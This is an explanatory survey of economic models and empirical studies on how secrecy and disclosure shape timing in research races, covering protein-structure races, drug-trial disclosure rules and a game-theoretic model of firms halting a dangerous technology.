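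| Share of failures made public (x) | First possible investment | Average date of the first investment | Chance of investing in a bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 1.06 | year 1.53 | 21% |
| 0.2 | year 0.92 | year 1.31 | 21% |
| 0.8 | year 0.60 | year 0.68 | 21% |
| 1 | year 0.53 | year 0.53 | 21% |

The third column covers only races in which some firm invests. Secrecy delays investment for two reasons. Until the first possible investment date, firms learn more slowly because they see fewer of each other's failures. After that, the winner's curse makes them hesitate.

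Hopenhayn and Squintani also found that secrecy delays the first move when values are private, but the firms in their race benefit from the delay, whereas the firms here do not.

### Why disclosure does not prevent bad investments

In the last column of the table, two effects of sharing failures offset each other exactly. Firms that share their failures are better at avoiding bad projects for any given investment date, but they also use the extra information to invest sooner.

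A firm is always exactly 70 percent sure that a project is good when it invests, so 70 percent of investments are in good projects. A good project never produces a failure, so some firm eventually invests in it. The 50 good projects in every 100 therefore make up 70 percent of all investments, which means there are about 71 investments in total, about 21 of them bad. These numbers don't depend on x or the number of firms.

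Firms invest at 70 percent confidence because competition drives their profits to zero. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose firm A expected a profit even from the latest date on which it might invest. It could win at that date only if its rivals sometimes planned to invest later or not at all. A rival that invests later can beat A only if A has found a failure, which means the project is bad, so the rivals must all earn nothing. But at the earliest date on which A might invest, the rivals are at least as confident as A. If A can profit then, so can they, by investing at that date or just before it.

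Disclosure would raise the profit of firms that were not racing. Suppose that the two firms agreed on a common investment date, shared the profit, and discounted the future at 10 percent a year. They would wait 4.4 years if x were 0.2 and 3.0 years if it were 0.8. In both cases they would invest in a bad project about 2 percent of the time, but the greater openness would raise their joint profit from 0.086 to 0.100. When the firms compete, they lose this gain along with the rest of the profit.

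### When disclosure does matter

The irrelevance result counts only the firms' profits as welfare. A planner might worry more about bad projects than the firms do, perhaps because bad products injure their users. In the example, 70 percent of investments are good, so investment harms society on average if the harm from a bad one is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the benefit from a good one. The planner would then want firms to invest later and would prefer secrecy.

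Bobtcheff and colleagues offer this as a possible argument against mandatory disclosure, but it is weak in the example. Secrecy postpones bad investments by seven or eight months on average when x falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but it doesn't prevent any of them. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the delay reduces the present value of the harm by about 6 percent.

A prize for second place has a larger effect. Suppose the losing firm earns 0.1 when the project is good. Staying out then has some value, so a firm waits until it is 78 percent sure the project is good before it invests, and the chance of investing in a bad project falls from 21 to 14 percent. The firms also earn a profit, because each can collect the second prize by letting its rival go first. But as long as both firms disclose at the same rate and do not discount the future, their total profit still doesn't depend on that rate.

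Disclosure affects profits when one firm is more open than the other. Lowering the cost of investing in the example from 0.7 to 0.6 puts it within the range the paper assumes for its policy results. With that cost, no discounting and no second prize, equally open firms invest in a bad project 33 percent of the time and earn nothing. If one firm instead announces every failure and the other announces none, the secretive firm learns from both firms' tests and can avoid projects that its rival has found to be bad. The open firm learns only from its own tests and knows that its rival is better informed. In a third of races it plans never to invest. The chance of a bad investment falls to 22 percent, and the secretive firm earns 0.067 while the open firm still earns nothing.

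Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that total profits are highest when the firms are as different as possible. A regulator could achieve this by requiring one firm to disclose and forbidding the other from disclosing, but most transparency rules have to treat all firms alike.

### Why a transparency rule can backfire

Suppose one firm announces none of its failures and the other announces half. If a new rule raises these rates to 50% and 100%, the gap between them is unchanged, but the firms' total profit falls from 0.033 to 0.027.

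The secretive firm benefits from its advantage when only its rival has found a failure. Let q be the chance that a given firm has found no failure in a bad project by the time investment can begin. The chance that only the rival has found one is then q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. In a winner-take-all race, firms invest so early that q is above one half, and greater openness makes them invest even earlier, which leaves fewer failures to learn from.

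If second place is worth enough, the same rule raises profits. With a second prize of 0.3, firms wait so long that both have usually found the failure in a bad project by the time investment begins. Starting earlier makes it more likely that only one firm has found it. Profit beyond the value of the second prize rises from 0.021 to 0.029.

With these numbers, greater openness for both firms always reduces profits if the second prize is below 0.1 and always raises them if it is above 0.175. Between those values, a moderate amount of disclosure gives the highest profits. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making competition less severe before promoting transparency. A scientific field might give more credit to the second team to report a result before requiring everyone to report failures.

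### Paying firms to admit failure

The advantage of secrecy also explains why firms may not want to disclose their failures. Once a firm in this model finds a failure, it has no further use for the project and gains nothing by hiding what it knows. But it benefits from being known in advance as a firm that doesn't disclose, because this makes its rival more cautious.

Bobtcheff and colleagues let a planner offer a reward for each disclosed failure. Each firm then publicly commits to a disclosure rate before the race begins. Secrecy gives a firm a large advantage if it expects its rival to disclose everything, but no advantage if it expects its rival to disclose nothing, in which case it may as well disclose and collect the reward. Each firm therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

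In the example with an investment cost of 0.6 and no second prize, the best reward is 0.067. Each firm is then equally likely to commit to full disclosure or complete secrecy, so half the time they make different choices and one of them earns a profit. A reward of 0.133 or more would lead both firms to disclose everything, and competition would eliminate their profits again. With no reward, both would disclose nothing, and the outcome would be just as bad.

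In general, the best reward is

D* = y(1 − y)I/2, where y = p0(1 − I − s)/[(1 − p0)I]

and s is the second prize. It rises slightly, to 0.075, as the second prize grows to 0.1. It then falls, because firms that can do well by coming second have less reason to seek an advantage through secrecy.

This recommendation depends heavily on firms being able to commit in advance, which Bobtcheff and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. If firms could decide whether to disclose after finding a failure, they would accept any reward, so even a moderate subsidy would produce full disclosure. The scheme also requires proof of failure. Without it, every firm would claim that the project was bad to scare off its rivals, and nobody would believe the claim.

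### Failure without a race to invest

A firm can have a stronger reason to hide a failure if it can switch to another line of research. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013; journal version 2016), two firms begin on the same risky line. If a firm learns that this line is a dead end, it moves to a safer but less valuable one. It wants its rival to stay on the dead end so that it can work on the safe line alone. Neither firm can see which line the other is working on, but both can see a successful discovery.

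As in the investment race, silence is discouraging, because a firm would announce a success but not a dead end. If μ is the initial chance that the risky line is good and the rival makes discoveries at rate λ, a firm that has seen nothing by time t puts that chance at

μ/[1 + (1 − μ)λt].

A firm becomes more pessimistic about a line of research when a fast rival has reported nothing than when a slow one has. The less productive firm therefore loses confidence sooner and eventually moves to the safe line, even though it has not found a dead end itself. Secrecy keeps firms working on lines that their rivals know to be useless, but it also makes the less productive firm give up on lines that may still be good.

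Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with numbers based on the pharmaceutical industry. The risky line starts with a 17 percent chance of being good. After three years without news, the weaker firm puts that chance at just under 6 percent and switches away from the line. Together, the firms spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for every successful drug, at a cost of $499 million, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they shared their dead ends.

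The loss hardly depends on how valuable the safe line is. Even if its net return is only $1, firms prefer to hide their dead ends, and the total value of their research is 12 percent lower than it could be. If the safe line were worth nothing, they would have no reason to hide anything. The incentive to hide can do this much damage even when a small payment would remove it. When the net return is $1, a payment of 50 cents from its rival is enough to persuade the weaker firm to report a dead end, and 20 cents is enough for the stronger one. When the net return is $10 million, the payments rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million. In each case, the rival pays through an intermediary that can verify the failure.

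In Akcigit and Liu's model, both firms should disclose everything, whereas in the investment race full disclosure by both firms leaves them with nothing. The results differ because firms in Akcigit and Liu's model cannot claim a prize based on partial evidence. They must wait for a discovery, so better information helps them choose what to work on without tempting them to move too soon.

Firms can also hide how promising they thought a project was at the outset. In *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010), each of two firms receives a private signal about the project before it starts, then pays to stay in the race until it quits or one of them makes the invention. Each firm can see when the other quits.

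In this race, a firm is encouraged when its rival keeps going, because only a firm with a good enough signal would stay in. Suppose firm A plans to give up in June if firm B is still working then. If B quits in May, A learns that B's signal was only just good enough to keep it going until May, whereas A had assumed the signal was probably much better. A therefore quits immediately and regrets not quitting sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

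When the curse occurs, the two firms together do more research than they would have done with shared signals. But secrecy can also shorten research. If the more efficient firm has a poor signal, it may quit first and leave the work to a rival with higher costs, which gives up sooner than the efficient firm would have. In the paper's main example, total research can be longer, shorter or the same as with shared signals, depending on how the two firms' signals compare.

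Moscarini and Squintani propose a way to detect this kind of hidden information. If firms could see each other's signals, those with different costs would almost always quit at different times, so simultaneous exits by dissimilar firms suggest a survivor's curse. They mention the teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe that began trying to build "fifth generation" computers in the 1980s and all gave up around the early 1990s. However, the few machines the teams produced also failed commercially, and such public bad news might have ended the projects at about the same time even if nothing had been hidden.

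### When sharing results makes researchers more patient

Failures in science are often less conclusive than in these models. An experiment may produce nothing, or a modest result that makes a breakthrough seem less likely without ruling it out. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023) add this kind of learning to a preemption game in *The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning*. Two researchers each run one experiment per period. A researcher with a modest result can publish it and end the race, or continue and hope for a breakthrough.

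Whether secrecy makes researchers more patient depends on the numbers. Suppose there are two periods, a modest result is worth 1 and a breakthrough 8, and payoffs in the second period count for 90 percent as much. Breakthroughs are possible with probability 0.6. The table shows the expected payoff from waiting until the second period for a researcher with a modest result, if her rival waits too. She compares this with the 1 she would get by publishing now.

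| What she knows about her rival | Experiments rarely work | Experiments usually work |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has no result | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| The rival has a modest result | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Nothing, because results are private | 0.94 | 1.09 |

In the middle column, an experiment produces a result 30 percent of the time, and 30 percent of results are breakthroughs if breakthroughs are possible. In the last column, these figures are 70 and 40 percent.

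When experiments rarely work, openness leads to more experiments. A researcher with a modest result will wait if she can see that her rival has nothing, but if she can't see her rival's results, the risk that the rival also has a modest result is enough to make her publish. When experiments usually work, secrecy leads to more experiments, because a researcher who sees that her rival also has a modest result will publish, while one who can't see her rival's results will risk waiting.

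Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues show that openness prolongs research and raises the researchers' payoffs when breakthroughs are probably impossible, would be rare even if possible, and experiments often fail. They argue that these conditions describe much of science, and that their result supports calls for researchers to share more. The full comparison covers only two periods, although they extend part of it to races of any length. It also assumes that researchers settle on the best available equilibrium. Open races also have hastier equilibria, as Hopenhayn and Squintani's visible race does, so openness would not guarantee more patience.

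Their result differs from Hopenhayn and Squintani's because the researchers are also learning whether a breakthrough is possible, and they benefit from combining what they know. It differs from the result for hidden failures because good news and bad news have different effects. When a single failure is conclusive, firms that see each other's failures become confident and invest sooner. When researchers are hoping for a breakthrough, knowing that a rival has found nothing can be a reason to continue.

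### When the move is hidden too

In the investment race, a rival's inaction was bad news partly because everyone would have seen it invest. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) removes this source of information. Two players collect evidence at a cost before choosing between a risky action and a safe one, and neither sees the other's evidence or choice. For example, a company may decide to mass-produce a self-driving car, and its rival may make the same commitment before the first company's cars are on sale.

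The title refers to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied when a single decision-maker should stop collecting evidence. She continues while uncertain and acts once she is confident enough either way. A rival gives her another reason not to wait, because the first to take the risky action earns more than the second.

A player who can't see her rival's moves learns nothing from seeing none, so no winner's curse holds her back. Bai argues that the fear of being beaten is therefore stronger than in the race with visible investment, and that players collect less evidence. When they start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they collect none at all and choose at random between the risky and safe actions. This can happen even if evidence is free, because a player who stops to collect it may lose her lead. When they are less optimistic, they collect evidence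 for a while and then take the risky action at a random date. When they are more pessimistic still, they choose at random whether to enter the competition.

Rivals thus tend to be more cautious when failures are secret and hastier when the decision to go ahead is secret. The finding about haste is less certain because it comes from comparing two models that also differ in other ways. In Bai's game, for example, the second player can still earn a good return, and evidence can prove the project either good or bad.

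### Hiding a partial breakthrough

A competitor may also hide progress short of a finished invention. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, by Kim and Poggi, shows how this can mislead a rival into working on the wrong thing. Firms race to finish a product, and each can develop it with an old technology or first look for a new one that would speed up development.

Suppose the old technology takes four years on average, while the new one takes two years to find and one more to use. Both firms should start by looking for the new technology. But if firm A finds it first, A will probably finish within about a year. Firm B then has a 20 percent chance of winning if it switches to the old technology, and only a 17 percent chance if it keeps looking for the new one. If A hides its discovery, B doesn't know to switch. Hiding it therefore raises A's chance of winning from 80 to 83 percent if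 B keeps searching.

A could instead patent the technology and charge B for a licence, which would speed up development for both. But the patent also shows B how far A has got. B can then switch to the old technology if it dislikes A's terms, so A can't charge as much. Kim and Poggi find that very large rewards discourage disclosure only if the law also strongly protects prior users. Such protection lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered secretly before someone else patented it. Without this protection, a firm that kept its discovery secret could lose the right to use it, so it would patent and license instead.

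Concealment can also change how hard competitors work. A standard result about races with several stages is that firms compete most intensely when they are close together. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) points out that this result assumes nobody can hide an intermediate success. When a rival hides one, a firm can fall behind without knowing it, and then it has no reason to slow down.

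## Evidence from science and industry

An ideal test of these models would hide rivals' progress from some researchers, reveal it to others, and compare how long each group waits. Studies of real races instead test narrower predictions, such as whether competition makes researchers rush, so conclusions about how secrecy itself affects timing are mostly inferences.

### Racing to solve protein structures

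The closest match to the models comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025) use this field in *Race to the Bottom* to test the prediction that more competition leads to shorter maturation delays and worse results. Teams keep their progress secret, but journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates the stages of every project and scores its quality.

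To solve a protein's structure, a researcher grows crystals of the protein, records how they scatter X-rays, then builds a model of the atoms and refines it until it fits the data well enough. The archive lists the date of the X-ray measurements and the date she deposited the structure, which is roughly when she submitted her paper. Hill and Stein treat the time between these dates as the maturation delay, which averages 1.7 years in university and company laboratories. This measure leaves out the work of growing better crystals, which can take longer than all the other steps combined, so a researcher who rushes that work may get a lower quality score without a shorter measured delay.

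The quality index combines three scores. The first measures how detailed the X-ray data is. The second measures how well the model predicts a tenth of the data, which the researcher set aside while building the model. The third counts parts of the protein chain that bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers can't exaggerate the quality of their work.

Hill and Stein also need to know which proteins looked important before anyone had solved them. They predict each paper's citations from facts that researchers knew in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discussed it, and call this prediction the protein's potential. They count a structure as contested if, when it became public, a second team had already deposited the same structure or a very similar one. This measure misses rivals who gave up before depositing.

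Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, using data on 16,215 structures. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures are contested, and the share is almost 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Researchers finish the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality is 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

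In Bobtcheff and colleagues' maturation theory, making every result more valuable doesn't shorten the time researchers let their work mature. Hill and Stein's model predicts something different because researchers choose their projects. Important proteins attract more teams, and the added competition makes every team hurry.

The evidence for worse results is stronger than the evidence for shorter delays. When Hill and Stein compare projects run by the same laboratory head, most of the quality gap remains, so careless researchers choosing important topics can't fully explain it. But the estimate of the time gap becomes too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

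### Competition or difficulty?

The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrinks the gap by only about a tenth. A more convincing check uses structural-genomics groups, consortia that aim to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they have much less reason to care about priority.

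Structural-genomics groups and other laboratories do work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rises, the other laboratories do worse work than the structural-genomics groups, and by the 90th percentile the gap is 0.4 standard deviations. Difficulty alone would not produce this gap, because quality would then fall just as steeply in both. The other laboratories also work faster on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups take slightly longer, a difference of more than four months, or about 20 percent of a typical delay.

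Quality still falls somewhat with potential in the structural-genomics groups. Either these groups care a little about priority, or important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein therefore regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. Comparing the overall speed of the two groups would be misleading, because structural-genomics researchers rarely wait to write a paper and so deposit about a year sooner at every level of potential.

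In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied what researchers believed about their rivals. Some of the 309 structural biologists imagined a project with less than a 10 percent chance of a competing team, and others imagined a chance of more than 90 percent. The first group said they would need 17 months to finish and submit, while the second said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, with larger cuts to important ones such as repeating the main experiments. A higher chance of competition also shortened the planned time in every other field surveyed, including ecology and optics.

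This is the most direct evidence that researchers hurry when they think a rival is likely, as the models of unknown rivals predict. Its main weakness is that the answers are about imagined projects and come from the roughly one in ten structural biologists who replied. It also doesn't test the effect of seeing a rival's progress, since neither group could see it.

Rushing matters more because others can't easily improve a rough structure. Hill and Stein describe a researcher who can spend a year on a good structure or six months on a poor one. If she chooses the poor one, anyone who wants a good one usually has to grow new crystals and spend a full year on it. Together, the two teams spend eighteen months on what one could have done in twelve. Later work recovers about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years to appear on average.

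Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, but fewer than four in ten of the repeats improved on the original. If only those improvements are counted, the range is $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. Even this narrower range assumes that nobody would have redone these structures without a race.

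### What the loser gets

Most of the models assume that the winner takes everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests this assumption with the same archive and finds that the losing team's paper gets 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets 79, or 44 percent of the two papers' total.

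Hill and Stein identify races using the archive's delay in releasing structures. Each structure stays hidden for two to six months after deposit, so two teams can both have finished before either learns of the other. A 2023 manuscript of the paper describes 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. Because both teams had essentially finished, the difference in their rewards comes mostly from the order in which their structures appeared. Stronger teams might win more often, which would exaggerate the penalty for coming second, but they found the outcomes hard to predict from the teams' records.

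The losing team is only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, but losing has a larger effect on where the paper appears. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that second-place work is almost 20 percent less likely to reach a top-ten journal and 24 percent less likely to become highly cited. In the manuscript, the citation gap shrinks to 5 percent between papers in the same journal, so editors seem to have more influence on the prize than readers do. Top journals rarely if ever accept a paper that has already lost the race when it is submitted, so the race is much closer to winner-take-all for a researcher who cares only about those journals.

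A consolation prize this large should make researchers far more patient. In the earlier illustration of maturation, a researcher who would lose everything waits 4 years. Suppose instead that a beaten researcher publishes at once and keeps 79 percent of what she would have earned by publishing first. The danger from the rival then shrinks to 21 percent of its former size, and the delay becomes

m = 1/(0.05 + 0.2 × 0.21) = 10.9 years.

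However, researchers act on their beliefs, which are much more pessimistic than actual outcomes. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists about a hypothetical project and compared their answers with outcomes recorded in the archive.

| | What researchers expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 66% | 85% |
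| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

With a penalty of 59 percent, the delay in the illustration would be 6.0 years instead of 10.9. Overestimating the chance of losing would shorten the delay further. If these answers reflect how researchers decide, some of the rushing in structural biology comes from mistaken beliefs about the rewards, and publishing the true figures might reduce that rushing without revealing anyone's progress.

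The penalty also depends on who loses. When a prominent laboratory beats a little-known one, it gets 66 percent of their combined citations. When the little-known laboratory wins, it gets 47 percent and the prominent one gets 53 percent. If the total stays the same, the little-known laboratory gets 28 percent fewer citations when it loses than when it wins, and the prominent one gets 20 percent fewer. In the maturation models, this would give the little-known laboratory more reason to hurry.

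These figures cover teams that lost at the last moment. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure had time to change direction. They took 1.3 years longer to deposit than teams beaten later, and often added more structures or wrote more about what the protein does. A hidden rival's success therefore does less damage when it becomes known early.

### Learning that a rival has failed

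In the model of hidden failures, a rival's failure is bad news for a firm's own project. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tests whether drug companies treat it that way. He follows 10,639 projects, each a drug aimed at one disease, through phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He checks whether a company is more likely to drop its project in the six months after a rival announces dropping one.

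A company's response to a rival's failure depends on what their projects have in common. If the rival's drug acts on the body in the same way and treats the same disease, the company becomes 109 percent more likely to drop its own project. That would raise the average rate from about 1.2 percent a quarter to about 2.5 percent. If the drugs act in the same way but treat different diseases, the increase is 17 percent. If they treat the same disease in different ways, the rate does not change on average, though companies with few competitors become more likely to continue. A rival's failure with a shared technology is thus evidence that the company's own project may fail too, as in a race with a common value, while a failure with a different technology only removes a competitor.

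In 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO blocker, citing the competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a third.

Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because each company's own trial went badly. Krieger finds no rise in exits during the nine months before a rival's announcement, which makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole effect. He estimates that without learning from rivals' announcements, companies would have kept phase II trials running for 1,683 more quarters in total, at a cost of over two billion dollars.

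Krieger's results support the assumption that failures are informative, but they don't test the winner's curse, because he studies failures that companies announced. Some projects in his data stay listed for years with no reported activity and no announcement that they have ended, so a competitor can't tell whether the company has given up.

### A rule that made results public

A 2017 change in US rules comes closer to a switch from hidden to public information. Companies already had to register most trials, so rivals knew which drugs were being tested. The new rule required companies to post results within about a year of a trial's end, even if the drug never won approval. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues find that the share of unsuccessful phase II trials with results made public within two years rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share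 for successful trials rose from 85 to 92 percent.

Drug development slowed after the rule. The median length of a phase II trial rose from 700 days to about 900. Companies had followed almost 70 percent of phase I trials with another trial of the same drug within a year, but they did so for fewer than half after the rule. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

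Cunningham and colleagues explain the slowdown by the value of letting a rival go first. Suppose a trial costs 2, a successful drug is worth 10, and the chance of success is 30 percent. Starting now earns 1 on average. Suppose also an 80 percent chance that the drug and a rival's similar drug are bound to succeed or fail together, with independent outcomes otherwise. If the firm waits and the rival succeeds, the firm's own chance of success rises to 86 percent and a trial is worth 6.6. If the rival fails, the firm skips the trial and saves its money. Waiting is therefore worth 30 percent of 6.6, or almost 2, before allowing for the lost time. The firm gets this benefit only if the rival publishes its result, so a disclosure rule makes waiting more attractive.

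Most of this evidence compares trials before and after 2017, and other things changed too. The slowdown began slightly before the rule took effect, perhaps because companies anticipated it or because trials were slowing anyway. Some trials begun in 2018 and 2019 were also still running when the pandemic disrupted medical research. Two other findings make the explanation more plausible. Universities and other non-industry sponsors disclosed far more results after the rule but slowed little or not at all. And among cancer trials before 2020, the slowdown was greater where many trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported, which is where a company would learn most by waiting.

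In the investment race of Bobtcheff and colleagues, publicizing failures has the opposite effect: firms invest sooner. But testing is free in that model and both firms do it, whereas a drug trial is expensive and a rival's trial can partly replace it. A drug company also can't win approval on partial evidence, as in Akcigit and Liu's model. The 2017 rule is therefore better evidence on free-riding on rivals' results than on preemption. Krieger assumed that companies do not delay trials to learn from rivals, because waiting uses up patent protection. His data end in 2014, and the assumption may have held until the rule made waiting more informative.

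### Patents and the end of an open norm

Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent patterns directly concern hidden progress, but they are weaker evidence. US patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, which fits their prediction that firms file sooner when they can see rivals' progress. But patent counts also rise when firms do more research or split one invention into several patents, and they don't show how long a firm held an invention before filing.

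The higher citation counts in computing and communications are also hard to interpret, because citations reflect how important a subject is as well as how finished the work is. In the protein data, the structures with the highest predicted citations are the worst executed. A highly cited patent may likewise cover a hasty invention in an exciting field. A better test would need data on when each firm made its invention and what it could see of its rivals when it filed.

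Structural biology once had a more open system. Hill and Stein recount that in the field's early days, researchers would announce that they had grown crystals of a protein, and others would usually leave them to solve its structure. A researcher could therefore make her breakthrough public and still take her time, because she was protected from rivals. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, the norm became too hard to enforce, and researchers began to hide what they were working on. Hill and Stein do not measure how this affected quality. Any decline might not be due to secrecy, because researchers lost their protection from rivals at the same time.

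## When stopping means halting a dangerous technology

In most of the races so far, a competitor stops by claiming the prize, and may do so too early. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that may stop too late. These firms stop by giving up further development of a technology that could destroy the whole industry. We call this halting, to distinguish it from claiming priority. A firm cannot see whether a rival has halted.

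Two firms advance at the same fixed speed, so a firm's level is the number of years it has spent developing the technology. A firm that halts keeps selling what it has already built. Its yearly profit, π(own level, rival's level), rises with its own level and falls as its rival's level rises. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of the disaster, λ, depends only on the leader's level and drops to zero once both firms have halted, because the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A firm that halts alone remains exposed to the disaster and loses business to a rival that keeps improving.

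Halting is permanent in this model. In an August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend this by pointing out that a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to restart, so restarting may not be worth the cost for a long time.

### How far firms go when they can see each other

A firm that develops for a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all at rate λ. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the same future profits.

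Imagine a firm that is level with its rival and believes that the rival will advance no further. It should halt at the first level t at which

π₁(t, t)/π(t, t) ≤ λ(t),

where π₁ is the rate at which profit rises with the firm's own level. Fudenberg and Koh call this level τR. If each firm sees at once when the other halts, they prove that neither ever goes beyond it.

The proof works backwards from τR. If one firm has already halted by then, its position really is frozen, so the other firm's best choice is to halt immediately. The same holds if the halted firm is further behind, because the gain from continuing is then no larger.

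If both firms are still active at τR, neither goes further. Either can halt, knowing that the other will see this and halt too. Going on would be worse for a firm than halting even in the best case, where its rival stayed at τR. The rival might also advance, which would lower the firm's profit and prolong the danger.

One of the paper's examples shows how far this is. Two firms share a prize that grows with their technology, and a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns

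e^(0.3x) × e^x/(e^x + e^y)

a year. When the firms are level, another year of development raises the prize at a rate of 30 percent and a firm's share of it at a rate of 50 percent. Its profit therefore grows at 80 percent a year as long as the rival stands still. The hazard rate is 0.2e^(0.4t), which starts at 20 percent a year and reaches 80 percent after 3.47 years. That is the ceiling.

The last firm to halt also does so no earlier than year 1.91. It has at least as much to gain from continuing as a firm whose rival never made any progress, and such a firm would continue until then.

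| Where development ends | Year | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best limit for both firms, if they could commit to it | 1.01 | 30% a year | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 43% a year | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 80% a year | 78% |

The firms do best together at year 1.01 because neither firm gains share when both advance, so the only benefit to weigh against the hazard is the prize's 30 percent growth. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to halt first, but with these numbers both firms go all the way to the ceiling. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the 78 percent is not a forecast. But the example shows that a hard limit on the race may not be safe, even when nothing is hidden.

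### When news of a halt arrives late

Suppose now that a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The firm then knows that its rival has halted, but not when.

A firm that has halted wants its rival to find out as soon as possible but has trouble proving it. An announcement alone wouldn't be convincing, because a firm that was still racing would also want its rival to believe it had halted.

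Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the firms have already reached the point where both would halt at once if they could see each other. Profit is e^(αx − βy), with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the hazard rate is constant at λ = 1 a year, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. The following values are in multiples of current yearly profit:

- If both firms halt, each gets 1/r = 10.
- If both race until the disaster, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18.
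- If a firm halts and its rival never finds out, it gets 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74.

Halting first is a gamble between the first outcome and the last. It pays only if the news travels fast enough, which happens when ω is above

rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

If news takes more than fifteen years to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, and in it the disaster is certain. Halting together is also an equilibrium, but nothing in the model ensures that the firms coordinate on it. If news takes less than fifteen years on average, every equilibrium ends in a halt unless the disaster comes first.

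The fifteen-year standard is easy to meet, given that the disaster takes only one year to arrive on average. At that threshold, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, which is enough because a joint halt is worth so much more than racing. The standard is stricter when firms are more impatient or gain more from each year of development, and looser when the technology is more dangerous, because the firms then have less to lose by halting.

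When news arrives faster, firms no longer race forever, but they may still stop too late. Each would rather halt second, because the firm that waits for confirmation gains a small lead. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end but neither wants to halt first.

Fast detection limits how long this can last. When ω is large, a firm gains about (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω in the example, by halting second rather than first. Each firm loses (λ − α + β)/r, also 7.5, for every year that both delay. A firm therefore gains only about as much from halting second as it loses during one average detection delay, so it won't hold out long.

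Fudenberg and Koh generalize this result. If losses from a rival's progress don't fade away, the hazard stays bounded, and detection is fast enough, firms overshoot the ceiling by at most order 1/ω in expectation.

However, the multiple of 1/ω can be large. With the example's numbers, the formula applies only when the average detection time is below 20 days. It limits the average overshoot to at most 15 days if detection takes a day, and at most five months if it takes a week. Five months is a long time when disasters arrive at a rate of one a year. The true overshoot may be much smaller, because the formula gives a worst case across all equilibria and uses generous approximations.

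### Doubting that the rival will ever halt

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and will halt when it learns that the firm has halted. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that may be a type that never halts, whatever it sees. The July version calls a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust", and the August version calls it "perceived rationality".

The model has three zones, depending on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In the middle zone, rational firms can halt together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium because neither would halt alone. When trust is high, a firm is willing to halt first. If the odds that a rival is rational are ℓ, and a firm needs odds of ℓ̄ before it will halt first, the chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)². In the example,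 if detection takes two years on average, the middle zone is where each firm puts the probability that its rival is rational between 9 and 17 percent.

Better monitoring may not make halting easier at every level of trust, because it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it confirms that its rival has halted. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the expected value of four plans, again in multiples of current yearly profit.

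| Average detection time | Halt now, when a rational rival also halts now | Wait for proof, when a rational rival halts now | Halt now, when a rational rival waits for proof | Race, when the rival never halts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

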